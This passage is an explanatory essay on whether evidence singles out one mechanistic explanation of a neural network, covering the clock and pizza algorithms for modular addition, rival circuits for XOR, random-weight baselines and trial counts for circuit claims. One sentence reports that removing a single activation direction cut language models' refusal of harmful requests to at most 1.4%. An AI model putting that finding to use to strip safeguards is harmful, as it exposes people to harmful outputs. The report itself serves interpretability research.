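An explanation of a network is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out among the candidates. Modular addition is a less clear case than it first seemed. Researchers had an algorithm that fitted a network's answers, its weights and the results of their interventions, but within six months another group found a different algorithm in very similar networks.

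### Clock and pizza

The original algorithm comes from Nanda and colleagues' study of addition modulo 113. Their network places the numbers from 0 to 112 at equal intervals around a circle. On the simplest such circle, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 20 at 63.7 degrees. The angles add up to 382.3 degrees, a full turn plus 22.3 degrees, which is the position of 7.

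The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. If *w* is the angle of one step, it combines the numbers *a* and *b* using two standard trigonometric identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On this circle the neighbouring answers, 6 and 8, would score 0.998, almost as much as 7. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Nanda and colleagues found three to eight of these frequencies.

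Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they called the clock. Another network, whose attention they held constant, also placed the numbers on circles, but instead of adding their angles it averaged the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them.

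A twelve-hour clock face shows how a network can find a sum from a midpoint. The pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 7 and 11 all add up to 6, because 18 wraps around to 6 on the clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 3 and the midpoint of the third lies in the direction of 9, so all three are on the line through 3 and 9. Every answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The method is named after pizza because the regions around these lines look like slices.

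The clock has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, and attention makes this possible. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary ReLU neurons can compute. The methods also produce different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8. A network that used only this circle could not tell the two pairs apart, although their sums are different.

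Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to distinguish the methods. For each network, they measured how much the score for the correct answer varied among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, and divided this by how much it varied across all pairs. The ratio is low if the difference largely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other. When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

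Anyone can calculate this ratio from the networks' outputs alone. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. Behaviour leaves open whether a network is a clock or a pizza if it includes only the network's answers, but not if it includes every score.

The explanation also depends on how researchers analyse the network. Earlier studies suggested that networks use a less interpretable method for multiplication than for addition, because the analysis found every possible frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* traces this result to a mathematical tool suited to addition. Using a tool suited to multiplication, it finds that the network converts multiplication into addition with discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization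 in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the sums.

### Testing every explanation of one network

The clock and pizza mechanisms belong to different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the evidence determines the explanation of a single network. They used networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

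They followed the two main strategies in the field. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers on its own and then interpret its neurons. An interpretation treats a neuron as a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1", and passes if the neuron's activity always matches the value of that step. The other is to start with an algorithm and search for a group of neurons that passes the swapping test described in the previous section.

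Neither strategy produced a unique explanation. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms in the swapping test, and each passed perfectly in more than one part of the network. Two algorithms for XOR can differ considerably, since one might check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, while another might check for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" separately.

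Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as conflicting only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way. The conflicts they found therefore don't come merely from describing the network at different levels of detail. But XOR has only four inputs, which allow 16 swaps for each group of neurons, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A larger task would provide more tests, though it would usually need a larger network, which has more candidate explanations.

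Some of the rival explanations may also be true together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to rule out the false ones. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. If an aeroplane can fly on either of its two engines, "the left engine is enough" and "the right engine is enough" are both correct. Similarly, if two circuits each compute XOR, the two explanations conflict only if someone claims that one circuit is the only mechanism.

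The paper recommends dealing with underspecification by restricting the permitted explanations, and with overdetermination by making more targeted interventions. Preferring small circuits is one such restriction, but it does not always help. The paper notes that Méloux and colleagues still had many conflicting circuits after selecting for both accuracy and minimal size.

### Explanations that fit by chance

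An explanation can also fit a network that has no relevant mechanism. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested so many locations in the salmon's brain that some, by chance, appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

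The paper makes the same point with BERT, a language model, using randomly set weights. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and found several statistically significant correlations between activations and whether the review was positive. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about films or opinions.

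Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because even random weights can preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. That success shows the information is available, but it doesn't show that the network computes or uses sentiment.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with the same design but random weights. If training made no difference, a trained network would score higher than all 20 random ones with a probability of 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted would fail this test, because they reached 100% accuracy on untrained networks. The paper calls the test a low bar. Passing it shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but two conflicting explanations can both pass. In that case, the paper recommends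 reporting every explanation that fits, not just the one the method found.

### Equal accuracy, unequal circuits

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask the more limited question of which particular claims about a mechanism an experiment can settle, and how many trials it would take. They find, among other things, that networks with equal accuracy can have circuits of different sizes.

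Thirty recurrent networks were trained to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All of them reached 100% accuracy. The swapping test was then applied to every group of hidden units in each network to find which units carried the information about odd or even. The smallest group that succeeded in more than 90% of cases contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

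They ran a similar test on six small GPT-2 models, which had to name the person who received something. One was OpenAI's original, and the other five were trained the same way except for the random seed. The table gives the success rate of each model's best pair of attention heads and the number of heads needed to exceed two thresholds.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Success of best pair | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
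|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 |

The number of heads is a crude measure of mechanism. Seeds 49 and 777 need the same number of heads at one threshold and different numbers at the other, because a five-point gap in success straddles 95%. The best pair of heads is also in similar layers across the five seed models, with one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10 in four of them, and in layers 8 and 9 in the fifth. These results show that accuracy does not determine how many heads carry the answer, but the models may still use the same algorithm, since one model may spread a step over more heads.

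### How many trials a claim needs

To work out what an experiment can establish, He and colleagues compare the real mechanism with the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. Suppose a researcher claims that swapping certain heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The closest rival has a rate of exactly 90%. Each swap provides a little evidence in favour of 94%, and the information distance is the average amount of evidence per trial. In general,

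information distance = max over *w* of min over *θ*′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(*θ*) ‖ *P*ₐ(*θ*′)).

Here *θ* is the real mechanism, *θ*′ stands for any mechanism that makes the claim false, and *w*ₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment *a*. KL is the average logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is under the real mechanism than under the rival. If *α* is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, then any procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim needs, on average,

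number of trials ≥ log(1/*α*) / information distance.

With a risk of 5%, the researcher in the example needs at least 293 trials. If the true rate were 91%, she would need at least 5,230, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. In a recurrent network, He and colleagues' procedure typically needed about four times as many trials as these minimums.

The distance is zero if the real mechanism and a rival give every outcome the same probability, because no outcome favours either one. He and colleagues constructed an exact example with two networks, one made of four units that feed back into one another and the other a chain of units with no feedback. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later will find the same probabilities in both, however many trials she runs. If she also records one unit inside, about 17 trials give odds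 of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. If she records all four units, she needs only about four trials.

He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of the kind they study has a counterpart without feedback that matches its input-output behaviour at that delay. The match holds only at that delay, and the researchers agree that a different measurement would distinguish the two networks. But a defender of the behavioural definition would have to know which measurement to add, since repeating the original one would never reveal the difference.

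Recording a network's internal activity does not always identify its mechanism either. In some five-unit networks with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length depended only on the product of those two units' reliabilities, so one reliable and one unreliable unit could look the same as two mediocre ones. Intervening on one of the unrecorded units removed the ambiguity.

He and colleagues then applied the theory to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each experiment, they registered a claim, such as "at most three heads suffice at the 90% threshold", and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed to confirm it. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. In 89% of cases, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

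This success rate does not apply to claims about circuits in general, because the researchers used pilot experiments to choose claims that were probably true and tested only those they expected to have enough resources for. Ordinary practice is less reliable. When the researchers imitated it by measuring success rates on 100 prompts and drawing conclusions directly from the results, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time.

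One example is enough to show that a small circuit is sufficient, but showing that no smaller circuit would do requires ruling out every alternative. Ruling out all pairs of attention heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. He and colleagues combined the two kinds of claim to establish exact sizes for some circuits. At the 90% threshold, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 uses exactly two heads to recall a country's capital in its 1.5-billion-parameter version, and exactly three in its 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions.

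None of these claims specifies what the heads compute, so they are compatible with Méloux and colleagues' finding that one circuit can have several interpretations. They can still be useful. In five of the models, He and colleagues confirmed that removing a single direction from the activations reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. A developer worried about tampering can act on this result without knowing how the models decide what is harmful.

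### Different circuits, one computation

A difference between two circuits may also come from the method that found them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth set of mixed words. To find circuits for each set, they used an automatic method that removes connections with little effect on the output. Three runs per set on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

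The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But connections found for one band also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states from one band could also replace those from another. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure might have missed this evidence that the models copy rare and common words by the same mechanism.

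Runs on the same band also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the method picks one of many equally good circuits. For example, if two connections can do the same job, a small difference in the data may determine which one the method removes.

A test that finds no difference may just be insensitive, so the researchers also trained small models on a task that requires two different rules. Their methods detected the separate mechanisms. They acknowledge that they could have missed very small differences between the bands, or differences in individual features within a component. They also show that lenient scoring can hide the problem. When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the method did not select. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

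Makou and colleagues compared circuits within one model, while He and colleagues compared different models, so their results do not conflict. But Makou and colleagues' warning applies to both comparisons, because a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in computation. Researchers also need a standard for when two computations are the same.

Sun and Toneva (2026) prove in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that there is no useful standard for when two networks share a mechanism unless the level of description is fixed. If two networks give the same outputs on a task, their mechanisms are identical at the coarsest level, where each is a single step from input to output. One can also build a larger network that runs both side by side and averages their outputs, and both mechanisms are then valid simplifications of that network. So if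 any level is allowed, any two networks that compute the same function count as having the same mechanism.

This applies to the clock and the pizza, which both add modulo 59 by placing numbers on circles. They differ only in how they combine the points, so only a description detailed enough to include that step can distinguish them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a single abstract algorithm for modular addition, which need not contradict Zhong and colleagues' claim to have found two. Sun and Toneva's combined network is plausible, because Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks sometimes run several algorithms in parallel.

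Once researchers fix the level, they can sometimes compare mechanisms without first describing them. Sun and Toneva compare two networks by making variants of each, changing only parts that do not matter to the task. They then check whether a network's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If not, they treat the two mechanisms as the same.

The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Nearly all the networks' answers were correct, but their internal states differed between algorithms. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms.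 The researchers knew which algorithm each network used because they had built it in. With an ordinary trained network, the result depends on which parts researchers decide do not matter, and this decision also sets the level of description.

### What follows for the two definitions

There is good evidence that behaviour does not determine mechanism, and some researchers conclude that the behavioural definition is too weak. Whether that follows depends on what the reader needs to predict. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to a single circle, it failed completely for certain differences between the two inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. An engineer who plans to simplify a network by deleting parts therefore needs to know which method it uses. Someone who only wants the sums needs only a description of the network's behaviour that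 covers every pair she will enter.

Researchers can list every operation an artificial network performs, which neuroscientists cannot do for a brain. The opposite objection, that the causal definition is too ambitious because even experiments inside a network do not determine its mechanism, is therefore misleading in one sense. However, the evidence may not settle which simplified account of those operations is correct, and sometimes there may be no single correct account. A claim to have found "the algorithm" is thus usually too strong unless the researcher specifies a level of description and has ruled out rival accounts at that level.

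Causal evidence still has an advantage over behavioural evidence alone. For a fixed set of permitted explanations, adding interventions to the tests can rule out some that fit the behaviour perfectly, but cannot make any new ones fit. However, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that this advantage depends on limiting the translation between the explanation and the network.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept several explanations, as long as each correctly predicts what the network does and how it responds to changes. This extends the thinking behind the behavioural definition to the inside of the network. It works well for tested changes. For an untested change, the accepted explanations may make different predictions, and an engineer who knows only one of them will not know there is a disagreement to check.
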